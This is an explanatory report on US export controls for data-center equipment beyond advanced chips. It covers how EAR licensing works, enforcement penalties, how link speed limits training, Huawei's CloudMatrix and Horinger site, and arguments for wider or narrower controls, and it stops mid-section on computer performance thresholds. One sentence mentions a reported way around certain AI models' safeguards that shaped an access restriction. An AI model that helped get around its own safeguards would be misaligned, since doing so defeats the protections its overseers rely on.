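# Export Controls on Data-Center Equipment Beyond Advanced Chips

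## What a data center contains and how export controls work

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. They cover weapons and "dual-use" items, which have both civil and military uses. Since October 2022 the most prominent dual-use controls have been those on advanced chips, the processors that train and run large artificial intelligence (AI) models. But these chips need a data center, with servers, switches, optical links, cooling and power equipment, software, and people who know how to put it all together. Export controls cover some of these things directly, some only when the buyer or the purpose raises concern, and many hardly at all.

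The United States has the most far-reaching rules. Its Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern dual-use exports. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the regulations, issues the licenses and enforces both, mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

### From the grid connection to the chip

The usual measure of an AI data center's size is the power it draws. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will use enough electricity for the population of Seattle, cover more land than 450 soccer fields and cost $32 billion, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Sites of that size are still rare. Quartz (2026) reported that five data centers of one gigawatt or more, each using as much power as a city and needing the output of a large nuclear plant, were due to come online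 during 2026. The 99 AI data centers in Epoch AI's July 2026 count had a combined 15.7 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment, an average of roughly 160 megawatts each. Cooling and other overheads add another 20 to 50 percent. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

Power arrives from the grid at high voltage. Transformers in a substation step it down, switchgear divides it among the buildings and isolates faults, and further transformers bring it to the few hundred volts that the equipment rooms use. If the grid fails, batteries supply power for some minutes while backup generators start. Inside each rack, power supplies convert alternating current to direct current, and a heavy metal conductor called a busbar carries it to the servers. AI computing can cause large swings in power demand because thousands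 of processors start and pause work together. NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, advertises 20 times more energy storage in its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack to keep the power steady.

Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat. A traditional air-cooled rack draws 5 to 10 kilowatts, while an AI rack draws more than 100, according to Gradient Flow's *AI's Design Constraints You Can't Abstract Away*. RDP's *GB300 NVL72* (2026), a hardware vendor's reference design, lists a sustained 120 kilowatts for a rack of 72 Nvidia processors. For the next generation, Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes the cooling for 227 kilowatts per rack. Air cannot carry off that much heat, so these racks use liquid cooling. According to Epoch AI, coolant runs through metal plates that absorb the heat, then leaves the rack and passes the heat to a separate stream of water, which releases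 it outdoors. Coolant distribution units, which are cabinets of pumps and heat exchangers, sit between the two loops. The outdoor cooling equipment is so bulky that Epoch AI's analysts look for it, along with backup generators, to find AI data centers in satellite images.

A rack is a steel frame full of servers. Each server holds AI processors (usually graphics processing units, or GPUs), ordinary central processors that organize the work, memory, some storage and network adapters. In the GB300 rack, 72 GPUs and 36 central processors work as a single machine because fast links join every GPU to the others. Interconnect means the switches, adapters, cables and optical modules that connect processors. Copper works over the short distances inside a rack. Between racks, optical modules turn electrical signals into light, and switches route traffic among thousands of processors. Processors exchange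 results constantly during training, so a slow network leaves expensive chips idle. Separate storage systems hold the training data and the model's saved states, and management software assigns jobs, monitors temperatures and power, and works around broken parts.

A data center also needs someone to design the site and integrate the equipment. Supermicro sells these services along with its hardware, from the site survey through project design and deployment to continuing support. Its basic unit has 1,152 GPUs in sixteen racks and uses up to 5 megawatts, and customers add units until the site is large enough. Export law has no equivalent unit, so an exporter classifies the server, switch, pump and control software separately, and their classifications can differ.

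### Four questions behind a license

The EAR start from freedom to trade. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 736*, a person needs no license for a transaction unless the regulations affirmatively require one. The agency's own guide for exporters, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 732*, reduces the inquiry to plain questions: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, and what they will do with it. (A fifth covers supporting conduct, such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons project.)

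The exporter classifies the item using the Commerce Control List, which describes items by their technical characteristics. The list has ten categories, including electronics, computers, and telecommunications and information security. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 738* explains how to read an entry's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 4A003, an entry for computers, the 4 stands for the computer category and the A for equipment. Other letters mark production equipment, materials, software and technology (technical know-how). The digits 003 fall in the range for national-security controls. Codes ending in 990 to 999, such as 4A994, mark a lower tier that mostly serves anti-terrorism controls and requires licenses for few countries. An item that the EAR cover but no entry describes is EAR99, a category that includes most ordinary commercial goods.

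The next step is to check the destination. Each entry on the list gives one or more reasons for control, and each reason corresponds to a column in the Commerce Country Chart, which has a row for every country. An X where the row and column meet means that the export requires a license. BIS gives the example of a $10,000 item in the fictional entry 2A000, bound for Chad. The item is controlled for national security and anti-terrorism reasons. Chad has an X in the relevant national-security column but not in the anti-terrorism column, and one X is enough to require a license. The same item could go to a country with no X in either column without a license, unless the buyer or the use raised a separate problem. Some entries don't use the chart. For advanced chips (ECCN 3A090), the regulations name the destinations in separate text.

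An exporter can ship some items that require a license without applying for one, by using a license exception, which is a standing permission that replaces an individual license when the exporter meets stated conditions. In the Chad example, the exception for low-value shipments does not apply because it is limited to $5,000, but another exception, for shipments to a broad group of countries, may apply. If no exception applies, the exporter must apply for a license, and BIS reviews the application under a license review policy. A presumption of approval means that BIS expects to approve the application, and a presumption of denial means that BIS expects to deny it unless the applicant overcomes that presumption. In case-by-case review, BIS starts with neither presumption.

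An export that needs no license based on the item and destination may still need one because of the recipient or the purpose. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations and requires a license for specified exports to them, often for all items subject to the EAR. End-use controls restrict exports for purposes such as missiles, military intelligence or, in China, supercomputers. Unless a particular rule is narrower, these restrictions cover all items subject to the EAR, including EAR99 goods, and license exceptions seldom apply. Many of the restrictions depend on what the exporter knows. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) stresses that "knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable, so avoiding awkward questions gives an exporter little protection.

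### Goods that are already abroad, or were never in the United States

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* applies the EAR to everything in the United States, including goods in transit, and to nearly all US-origin items wherever they are. A reexport, which is a shipment from one foreign country to another, can therefore need a US license, as can a transfer to a new user or a new use within a single country. A distributor in Singapore who resells an American switch to a customer in China has to ask the same four questions as the manufacturer did.

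A foreign-made item falls under the EAR if controlled US content makes up more than a set share of its value, called the *de minimis* level. Content counts as controlled if it would itself need a license for the destination. The threshold is 25 percent for most countries and 10 percent for a few heavily restricted ones, such as Cuba, Iran and North Korea. If a German factory builds a machine worth $100,000 with $20,000 of American parts that are controlled for both China and Iran, the machine falls under the EAR under this test when shipped to Iran but not when shipped to China. For certain goods, any amount of controlled US content is enough. One example is a foreign-made computer above a set performance level that contains certain controlled US chips and is shipped to one of a group of destinations that includes China.

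Companies can misjudge whether goods still count as American. Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, moved assembly and testing to South Korea after BIS added a customer to the Entity List. Its compliance staff borrowed a test from customs law, concluded that the work in Korea had made the goods foreign, and then applied the US content test, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). BIS considered the goods American all along. In February 2026 the company and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the transactions.

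The foreign direct product rule goes further, because it can cover goods that contain nothing American. It applies the EAR to certain items that manufacturers make abroad directly from specified US technology or software. It also covers certain items from a foreign plant if an essential piece of the plant's equipment is a product of such technology. The rule reaches so much of the chip industry because factories around the world use American design software and production tools. Morgan Lewis counts more than a dozen versions of the rule. Most combine a test of the product with a test of the destination, the buyer or the use. The advanced computing version applies to chips in ECCN 3A090 and to the computers and other listed equipment that contain them, whatever their destination. Another version covers a much broader range of goods for supercomputers in China or Macau.

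The German engineering company Bosch received a civil penalty of about $36 million in June 2026 under a version of the rule aimed at particular buyers, Miller & Chevalier report. Two of its German subsidiaries made sensors and automotive software using equipment derived from US technology, and Bosch knew that the Chinese company Huawei or its affiliates would be the end users. BIS found that Bosch's small compliance team lacked the expertise to handle the rule when it appeared in 2020. Coverage by the rule would not have been an offense by itself, because foreign goods that come under the EAR, like American goods, need a license only if another provision requires one.

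### The advanced-chip controls since October 2022

BIS created the current controls on October 7, 2022, with new list entries for advanced chips and the computers that contain them. It said the purpose was to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernization and surveillance (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). The first limits were based on a chip's processing power and the speed of its links to other chips, and Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China whose links ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In October 2023 BIS rewrote the limits around total processing performance and performance density, which covered both models, and extended the controls to more countries. Nvidia then designed the H20. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth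 memory, the stacked memory that feeds AI chips. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme in three tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It also required licenses for the H20, then in August 2025 approved sales to China on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds. In January 2026 it moved the more powerful H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China and Macau. The rule of November 19, 2026 formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule and added controls on remote access (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

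### A place on the list and a license requirement

Whether an item is on the Commerce Control List is a separate question from whether it needs a license for a given country, but people often use "controlled" to mean either. The H200, for example, has the same classification everywhere, but its licensing treatment depends on the buyer, the buyer's parent company and the place from which it is shipped.

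| Buyer of an H200-class chip | License needed? | Review policy |
|---|---|---|
| German-owned company in Germany | Not because of the destination | None applies |
| Government of the United Arab Emirates, or an approved company there | No individual license | None applies |
| Company in China, chip shipped from the United States | Yes | Case by case if the January 2026 conditions hold; otherwise presumption of denial |
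| Company in China, chip shipped from a third country | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| German subsidiary of a company with headquarters in China | Yes | Presumption of denial |

The treatment of the Emirates dates from July 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) announced license-free access for the government and approved companies under a US-Emirati AI cooperation framework. The last row reflects a license requirement that BIS introduced in November 2023 for companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The requirement applies wherever those companies operate. After the AI Diffusion Rule's status became uncertain, exporters were unsure whether the requirement still applied, and Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed in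 May 2026 that it did. As a result, a Chinese company has a better chance of getting an H200 in China than at its own subsidiary in Germany.

Case-by-case review also comes with conditions. The January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) covers chips with total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay orders from American customers, and that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips before export, and the recipient must screen its own customers to keep unauthorized users from reaching the chips over a network. BIS expected the change to add about 100 applications a year, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when they do not face a presumption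 of denial.

A supplier can normally export an EAR99 pump or cable to a commercial buyer in China without a license. But the supplier needs a license if the buyer is on the Entity List with a requirement that covers all items subject to the EAR.

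## The security argument for controlling more than chips

An American pump can be shipped to most commercial data centers in China without a license, but the processors it cools need one. The case for closing that gap rests on four claims: large-scale computing supports military, intelligence and cyber capabilities; it requires more than chips; a few suppliers control some of the other inputs; and denying those inputs would slow an adversary at an acceptable cost. Good evidence supports the first two. The third is true of very little of the equipment in a data center, and the fourth depends heavily on the third.

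### Military and cyber uses

When BIS introduced the chip controls in October 2022, it cited China's military modernization and surveillance. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for denying advanced AI computing to foreign adversaries, according to *AI and the American Dream*, Senate testimony by a Hudson Institute fellow (Feith 2026). The plan also called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and for pressure on allies not to replace the sales that American firms give up. In 2026 the Trump administration applied similar reasoning to AI models. According to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after concluding that their cyber capabilities, together with a reported way around their safeguards, could endanger national security.

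The link between computing and military power is stronger for cyber operations than for conventional strikes. Feith points to Israel's strikes on individual Iranian commanders and Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bombers, but neither example shows that the attacker needed a giant data center. In the cyber case, the models that alarmed the administration were among the most advanced available, and developers need very large clusters to train such models. Even there the link is loose, as American Action Forum notes that China's DeepSeek built highly capable models despite limited computing.

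These official statements also do not extend to cooling plant or transformers. According to Feith, the Action Plan names computing and chipmaking equipment. He recommends six bills to Congress, on chip sales, chip tracking, chipmaking tools, remote access, the copying of American models, and the equipment in subsidized American chip factories. American Action Forum uses "beyond chips" to mean chipmaking tools, cloud access and AI models. A control on data-center equipment would fit the government's stated purpose, but it needs its own justification.

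### How slow links waste fast chips

The security argument is easiest to make for interconnect. A large model does not fit in one GPU's memory, so developers divide it among many. In one common method, fully sharded data parallel training, each GPU stores a slice of the model and collects the remaining slices from the other GPUs over the interconnect. It does this twice in every training step, once in the forward pass, when the model makes its predictions, and again in the backward pass, when the system calculates how to correct them.

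Wang, Ebert and colleagues (2025), in *Memory and Bandwidth are All You Need for Fully Sharded Data Parallel*, give a simple way to estimate the cost. The transfer time is the size of the model in bytes divided by the speed of the link. A GPU can compute while data arrives, so each pass lasts as long as the slower of the two activities:

step time = max(forward computing, transfer) + max(backward computing, transfer)

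Suppose a model has 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which take up 26 gigabytes at two bytes each. Suppose also that a GPU computes the forward pass in 1.5 seconds and the backward pass in 3 seconds, and that the delay in starting each transfer is negligible.

| Link speed per GPU (gigabits per second) | Transfer time per pass | Step time | Useful output |
|---|---|---|---|
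| 200 | 1.0 s | 4.5 s | 100% |
| 100 | 2.1 s | 5.1 s | 89% |
| 50 | 4.2 s | 8.3 s | 54% |
| 25 | 8.3 s | 16.6 s | 27% |

At the slowest link speed, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs does the work of 2,700. The first halving of link speed reduces output by only 11 percent because most of the transfer still overlaps with computing. Once the transfer takes longer than both passes, each further halving of link speed halves the output.

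Wang and colleagues at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany also tested real clusters in the mild part of that range. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs, first with a network speed of 200 gigabits per second per GPU and then with 100. With long inputs, the GPUs reached 59 percent of their theoretical peak on the faster network and 55 percent on the slower one. The usual name for this share is *model FLOPs utilization*, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to aim for more than 40 percent. Larger models did much worse. One with 175 billion parameters reached only 17 percent on 512 GPUs, even with the faster links.

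The A100 dates from 2020, and faster chips make the problem worse. Under the formulas, when the network is the bottleneck, maximum utilization is proportional to link speed times free memory, divided by the chip's peak speed, so doubling only the chip's speed halves it. In the simulations of a 1.8-trillion-parameter model in *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), GPUs eight times faster increased output by a factor of only 1.4 when the fastest links joined groups of 64, and 1.59 when they joined groups of 128. The larger groups outperformed the smaller ones by 25 to 39 percent.

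Network failures also interrupt training. Switches and cables caused 35 of the 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training for Meta's Llama 3, according to *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026). Layout matters as well as hardware, and the *Hitchhiker's Guide* warns that assigning a job to scattered servers in a 512-GPU cluster can make it two to three times slower.

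A modest limit on link speed would still not stop large-scale training, because developers can keep fast links within groups of chips and exchange data between the groups less often. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) works through an example in which training needs only 13.1 megabytes per second between groups. An ordinary 200-gigabit link carries almost 2,000 times as much. To make training about 100 times slower, the example sets a limit of 125 kilobytes per second, at which loading a Llama model into memory would take about 75 days. The paper proposes this for an agreement whose members accept restrictions on their own data centers. An export control could not hold buyers anywhere near that limit, because even mediocre links far exceed it.

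### What cooling and power limit

Fast copper links work only over short distances, so designers pack processors tightly, which concentrates heat. Air cooling becomes impractical beyond roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack, according to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026), a survey by an optical network engineer. A company without liquid cooling can still run the same chips, but it has to spread them over more racks and connect them over longer distances.

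A data center can run only as many chips as it can power and cool. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, draws about 145 kilowatts, so 100 megawatts for computing supports roughly 690 racks, or 50,000 GPUs. Better cooling can reduce the power used for overhead, but it cannot raise the number of GPUs by much. Cruzes lists grid capacity, transformers, cooling equipment and water among the hard limits on a location, and points out that companies can install computers much faster than utilities can build substations.

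An operator can get around a limit on density by using more floor space and more optical links. If the work can be divided, it can also get around a limit on power at one site by building at another. Both workarounds require more equipment and waste more energy, but they can be worthwhile for a country with plenty of electricity.

### CloudMatrix 384: more links, more power, weaker chips

Huawei has made that trade with its CloudMatrix 384, which combines 384 Ascend 910C processors. Each has about a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell GPU, according to *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), a report by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis. Together the processors deliver 300 petaflops (300 quadrillion calculations per second) in the 16-bit format common in training, compared with 180 for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. Huawei's system also has 3.6 times the memory capacity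 and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth.

The network makes this possible. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Huawei engineers, describes a system with twelve racks of processors and four racks that hold only switches. Each of the 48 servers has seven switch chips, and the switch racks contain another 112, for a total of 448 switch chips to connect 384 AI processors. A server has as much bandwidth to the rest of the system as it has internally, and Huawei reports that bandwidth between processors in different servers is less than 3 percent lower than within one server.

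Copper could not carry data fast enough over the distances involved, so Huawei used optical links throughout its CloudMatrix cluster. Patel and colleagues count 6,912 optical modules, or 18 per processor. They and heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* put the speed of each module at 400 gigabits per second, while Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* puts it at 800. In 2022, Nvidia announced a 256-GPU system with many optical links but never put it into production, because the modules made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable.

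Huawei's system draws 559 kilowatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working*, which means it uses about 2.3 times as much energy per calculation as the Nvidia rack. But the load is spread over sixteen racks, an average of 35 kilowatts each. That is only a little above the practical range for air cooling, so the design is easier to cool.

CloudMatrix's lead over Nvidia's rack, 300 petaflops to 180, holds only for 16-bit calculations. Nvidia's rack reaches 1,440 petaflops in a 4-bit format, heise online reports, and the Ascend chip supports nothing below 8 bits. Huawei tested the system by running DeepSeek's R1 model for users, and Zuo and colleagues report that it produced more output per unit of computing power than Nvidia's H100 and H800 did in published results. Those Nvidia chips are a generation older than Blackwell, and the test did not cover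 training. Still, CloudMatrix shows that a company can build a competitive system from inferior processors if it can get enough switches, optical modules and power.

It also needs enough processors, for which Huawei relied on foreign suppliers. Patel and colleagues report that Taiwan's TSMC made the great majority of the Ascend 910B and 910C chips, after Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through another company. Huawei also stockpiled 13 million stacks of Samsung's high-bandwidth memory, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910C chips. By contrast, the analysts count domestic production of networking equipment among China's strengths. Huawei's next generation of clusters will link up to 15,488 chips with optical connections, but Huawei has shelved selling them abroad because it cannot meet demand in China, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips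 supply* (Shilov, 2026).

### Horinger: chips or facilities?

In November 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate that bears directly on which input is scarce. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia to identify the cooling towers and chillers on the roofs. They calculated how much heat this equipment could remove and inferred from that how much power the computers inside could use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts, and three of the four were running.

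The analysts then used data on Huawei's sales to estimate that the racks held about 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 older 910B processors, equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100s, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China, but it has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag in chip performance and efficiency to US export controls and describe China's energy as abundant.

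Horinger alone is not conclusive, because the site also has little power by American standards. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the three running buildings at 170 megawatts. If Huawei filled that capacity with GB200 racks, it would have the equivalent of roughly 210,000 H100s, 2.6 times as many as it has now. That would still be less than a fifth of Colossus 2's total. Better chips would close part of the gap, and the rest comes from the size of the site.

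The national figures are clearer evidence that chips are the tighter constraint. Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C processors by the end of March 2026, according to Cottier and Bye. If all of them ran in CloudMatrix systems, they would draw about 1.3 gigawatts. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi 2026), which tracked more than 1,000 facilities, puts China's data-center capacity at more than 24 gigawatts. Much of that capacity serves ordinary cloud computing and could not take AI racks without new cooling. But the gap is very wide, and Chinese builders are adding capacity quickly. Epoch AI estimates that operating power at Horinger rose from 42 to 170 megawatts between March and August 2026. It also uses a reported occupancy of about 76 percent for racks in the area, so roughly a quarter of them were empty.

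Other Chinese projects support the same reading, though the evidence is weaker. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) cites a report that Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, has finished a one-gigawatt data center with only Chinese chips and switched on part of it. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, describes a domestic cluster of 100,000 processor cards in a hall of about 2,000 square meters. If those figures are right, the hall holds about 50 cards per square meter, which would be extremely hard to cool with air. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) likewise describes electricity as China's strong point.

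Meanwhile, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Feith cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that Huawei's 2026 output will be 1 to 2 percent of American production. The two comparisons use different baselines, but by either one, China has room for far more chips than it has available to install.

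### Five tests for each kind of equipment

Even where chips are the tighter limit, controlling other equipment could add to the pressure. Whether it would depends on five conditions. The equipment should be *necessary* for a large AI site. Its *supply* should be concentrated in a few firms whose governments will cooperate. *Foreign availability* should be low, since buyers who can find a comparable product elsewhere will switch suppliers. Exporters and customs officers should be able to *identify* the AI version by a measurable feature. The control should also do little *harm to civil trade*.

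Chips and chipmaking tools are the benchmark for supplier concentration. Three American firms, Nvidia (67 percent), Google (18 percent) and Amazon (11 percent), supplied 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, according to American Action Forum. The United States, Europe and Japan accounted for 89 percent of the value added in chipmaking equipment in 2024. The table's ratings for chips and chipmaking tools are based on these market shares. The other ratings are judgments based on how the equipment works, what Chinese operators already run and what American operators buy from China.

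| Equipment | Necessary? | Concentrated supply? | Available to China from other sources? | Easy to identify? | Harm to civil trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips (for comparison) | Yes | Very high | Partly: domestic chips are weaker and scarce | Yes, by performance | Moderate |
| Chipmaking tools (for comparison) | Yes, to make chips | Very high among allies | Limited for the most advanced tools | Yes | Moderate |
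| Switch chips | Yes, for large training jobs | High at the top speeds | Increasingly: Huawei has its own switch system | Yes, by bandwidth | Moderate to high |
| Optical modules | Yes, beyond a single rack | Low from a US standpoint: China is a major supplier | Yes | Yes, by speed | High |
| Liquid cooling | For dense racks | Low | Probably | Partly: many parts are generic | Moderate |
| Chillers | Often; depends on climate and design | Low | Probably | No | High |
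| Generators | Not for training; important for steady service | Uncertain | Uncertain | No | High |
| Transformers | Yes | Low from a US standpoint: China is a major supplier | Yes | No | Very high |
| Backup power (batteries and their electronics) | Useful but replaceable | Low from a US standpoint: China leads in batteries | Yes | No | High |

Switch chips come closest to the standard. Engineers can measure their bandwidth, so a rule can set a threshold, and American products are still better. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, lists cluster-scale networking, software and performance per watt among the advantages of Nvidia's H200 over Huawei's chips. But Huawei has already built a switching system for 384 processors, so a control would deny China the best switches, not all of them. It would also cover equipment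 for ordinary cloud and telephone networks unless the threshold was high.

Optical modules are just as necessary but a much poorer target for export controls. Feith lists these modules, also called optical transceivers, among the hardware in American data centers that often comes from China, along with transformers, power inverters and AI servers. He worries that an adversary could tamper with this hardware, so he wants Washington to restrict what American data centers *import*. An export restriction on the same goods seems unlikely to achieve much. American companies would lose customers to the Chinese suppliers that the United States itself buys from, and Beijing, which has restricted supplies of its own, could retaliate in a market where it is strong.

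The same reasoning applies to power equipment. Feith lists batteries among the industries that China has built up or come to dominate. Transformers also cannot be identified as AI equipment, because the same unit can serve a data center, a factory, or a hospital, and its specification sheet does not mention AI.

The evidence on cooling and generators is weaker. The satellite images show that Huawei obtained the cooling towers, chillers and backup generators it needed at Horinger, but not who made them. If Chinese operators depend on imported engines for their largest generators, a control could cause delays. It would probably harm commercial services more than training, because a developer can resume training from a regularly saved copy of the model after a power cut, while a bank or hospital can't return to where it was an hour earlier.

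### The case for going wider

Advocates of wider controls can argue that the current ones leak. Feith cites an independent estimate that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median, roughly 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in the country. Smuggled chips still need switches and cooling, so controlling that equipment would give enforcers another chance to stop the buyer. Huawei also used the network in CloudMatrix to make up for weak processors, and interconnect is the natural place to begin if a government wants to close off that workaround. The control would not have to be perfect. If inferior switches left Chinese clusters 10 percent less productive, the loss would be the same as taking away a tenth of their chips.

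The workaround, however, is also evidence of China's own strength in networking. To keep Huawei from making better switch chips, the United States would have to restrict the factories and tools that produce them, which it already does. Controlling the matching American switches is a more promising way to limit the use of smuggled American chips. But smugglers often move complete servers with the GPUs, links and network adapters inside, and those servers already need a license.

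Another argument for controlling more than chips now is that China's chip shortage may ease, and other inputs could then matter more. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory will narrow from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But it also expects Nvidia's advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory to grow from almost three times to nine, so chips would remain the limit, for a different reason. Waiting until 2028 to impose wider controls would also give Chinese makers of switches and cooling equipment two more years of experience.

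### The case for staying narrow

Supporters of narrow controls argue that if Chinese operators have space and power to spare but few chips, the most useful government policy is to keep them short of processors. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. No plausible restriction on pumps or transformers could offset that. Tang and Tran find that the US has never settled whether its policy is meant to cap China's capability, slow its progress or merely shape the conditions under which it develops. Licensing H200s while denying the cables that connect them would make the policy even harder to understand.

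The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) favors narrower controls than current policy. It supports the restrictions on the most advanced chipmaking machines agreed with Japan and the Netherlands but opposes broad bans on chips, arguing that "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish." It says broad controls take revenue from American firms and give Chinese buyers a reason to develop local suppliers. Tang and Tran add that each new layer of conditions can shorten the period in which China depends on American products, and the controls rely on that dependence for leverage.

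The argument that controls help Chinese suppliers is weaker for chips than ITIF assumed. ITIF expected the Ascend 910C to match the H100, but Cottier and Bye put it at about 76 percent of the H100's performance, and Huawei says demand exceeds supply. Feith replies that China set out to dominate high-speed rail, solar power and electric vehicles without such controls to provoke it, so lifting them would not end its drive for self-reliance. But his reply is strongest where China cannot yet make a good substitute. China can already make good transformers and optical modules, so controlling them would give Chinese firms extra customers while denying Chinese data centers little.

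Narrow controls also have weaknesses. Restrictions on tools affect future production but not the chips China already has. They also failed to stop Huawei from obtaining TSMC's wafers through an intermediary. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc through CoCom. American Action Forum concludes that those controls delayed the bloc's progress but did not prevent it from getting the technology. By that standard, an additional control is worthwhile if it adds delay without doing disproportionate harm. Most cooling and power equipment would not meet this standard, but high-end switch chips could if other supplier countries join in and the threshold exempts ordinary networks.

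## Servers and network equipment on the control lists

US rules classify a server mainly by the processors inside it and a network switch mainly by whether it encrypts traffic. An AI server therefore needs a license for China, while the switches, adapters and optical modules that connect thousands of such servers usually don't. A wider control would make the most sense for high-end switches. The Commerce Control List already has an entry that could cover them, but exporters have good grounds for classifying them elsewhere.

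### Servers that contain an advanced chip

ECCN 4A090 covers computers, "electronic assemblies" (such as circuit boards) and components that contain at least one chip meeting the limits of 3A090, the entry for advanced chips, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. A server with seven ordinary processors and a single H200 is therefore covered. Paragraph 4A090.a applies to equipment containing the more powerful chips in 3A090.a, and 4A090.b applies to equipment containing the weaker chips in 3A090.b.

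The heading of 4A090 also mentions "related equipment," but both paragraphs under it cover only items that contain an advanced chip. The entry therefore doesn't cover a server chassis that leaves the factory without GPUs, or a switch or power supply without an advanced chip, even if the customer plans to use them with H200s.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

The exporter also has to check 4A003.b, an older entry that covers computers with an Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) above 70 weighted teraflops (WT). A teraflop is a trillion calculations per second. APP counts only calculations on numbers at least 64 bits long, the precision that scientific simulations need:

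APP = (W₁ × R₁) + (W₂ × R₂) + … + (Wₙ × Rₙ)

R is a processor's peak 64-bit rate in teraflops, which is its calculations per cycle multiplied by its cycles per second. W is a weight of 0.9 for "vector processors," which have special hardware for long rows of numbers, and 0.3 for all others.

Suppose a server has two ordinary central processors with 64 cores each, and each core performs 32 calculations per cycle at 2.5 billion cycles per second. One processor reaches 64 × 32 × 2.5 billion, or 5.12 teraflops. The pair reaches 10.24 teraflops, and multiplying by the weight of 0.3 gives an APP of 3.07 WT.

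The same calculation applies to an AI server. Nvidia's H200 can perform up to 67 trillion 64-bit calculations per second, while the newer B300 can perform only a little more than one trillion because Nvidia gave up most of the chip's 64-bit capacity to make room for AI arithmetic.

| Server | Peak 64-bit rate (teraflops) | APP (WT) | Above 70? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary central processors | 10.24 | 3.07 | No |
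| Eight Nvidia H200s | 536 | 160.8 | Yes |
| Eight Nvidia B300s | About 10 | About 3 | No |

By this measure, one of the most powerful AI servers on the market rates no higher than an ordinary office machine. The weight of 0.3 appears to be correct for both Nvidia servers, because the definition of a vector processor requires registers with at least 64 elements and Nvidia's GPUs work on groups of 32. Using the vector-processor weight of 0.9 would triple both results, but neither server would cross the limit.

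The formula adds together only processors that work at the same time and share memory through hardware, as the eight GPUs in a server do over their fast internal links. It doesn't combine processors connected only by a local area network, so an exporter shipping a thousand servers rates each one separately, even if the buyer will join them into one cluster.

### Why the limit rose from 0.75 to 70

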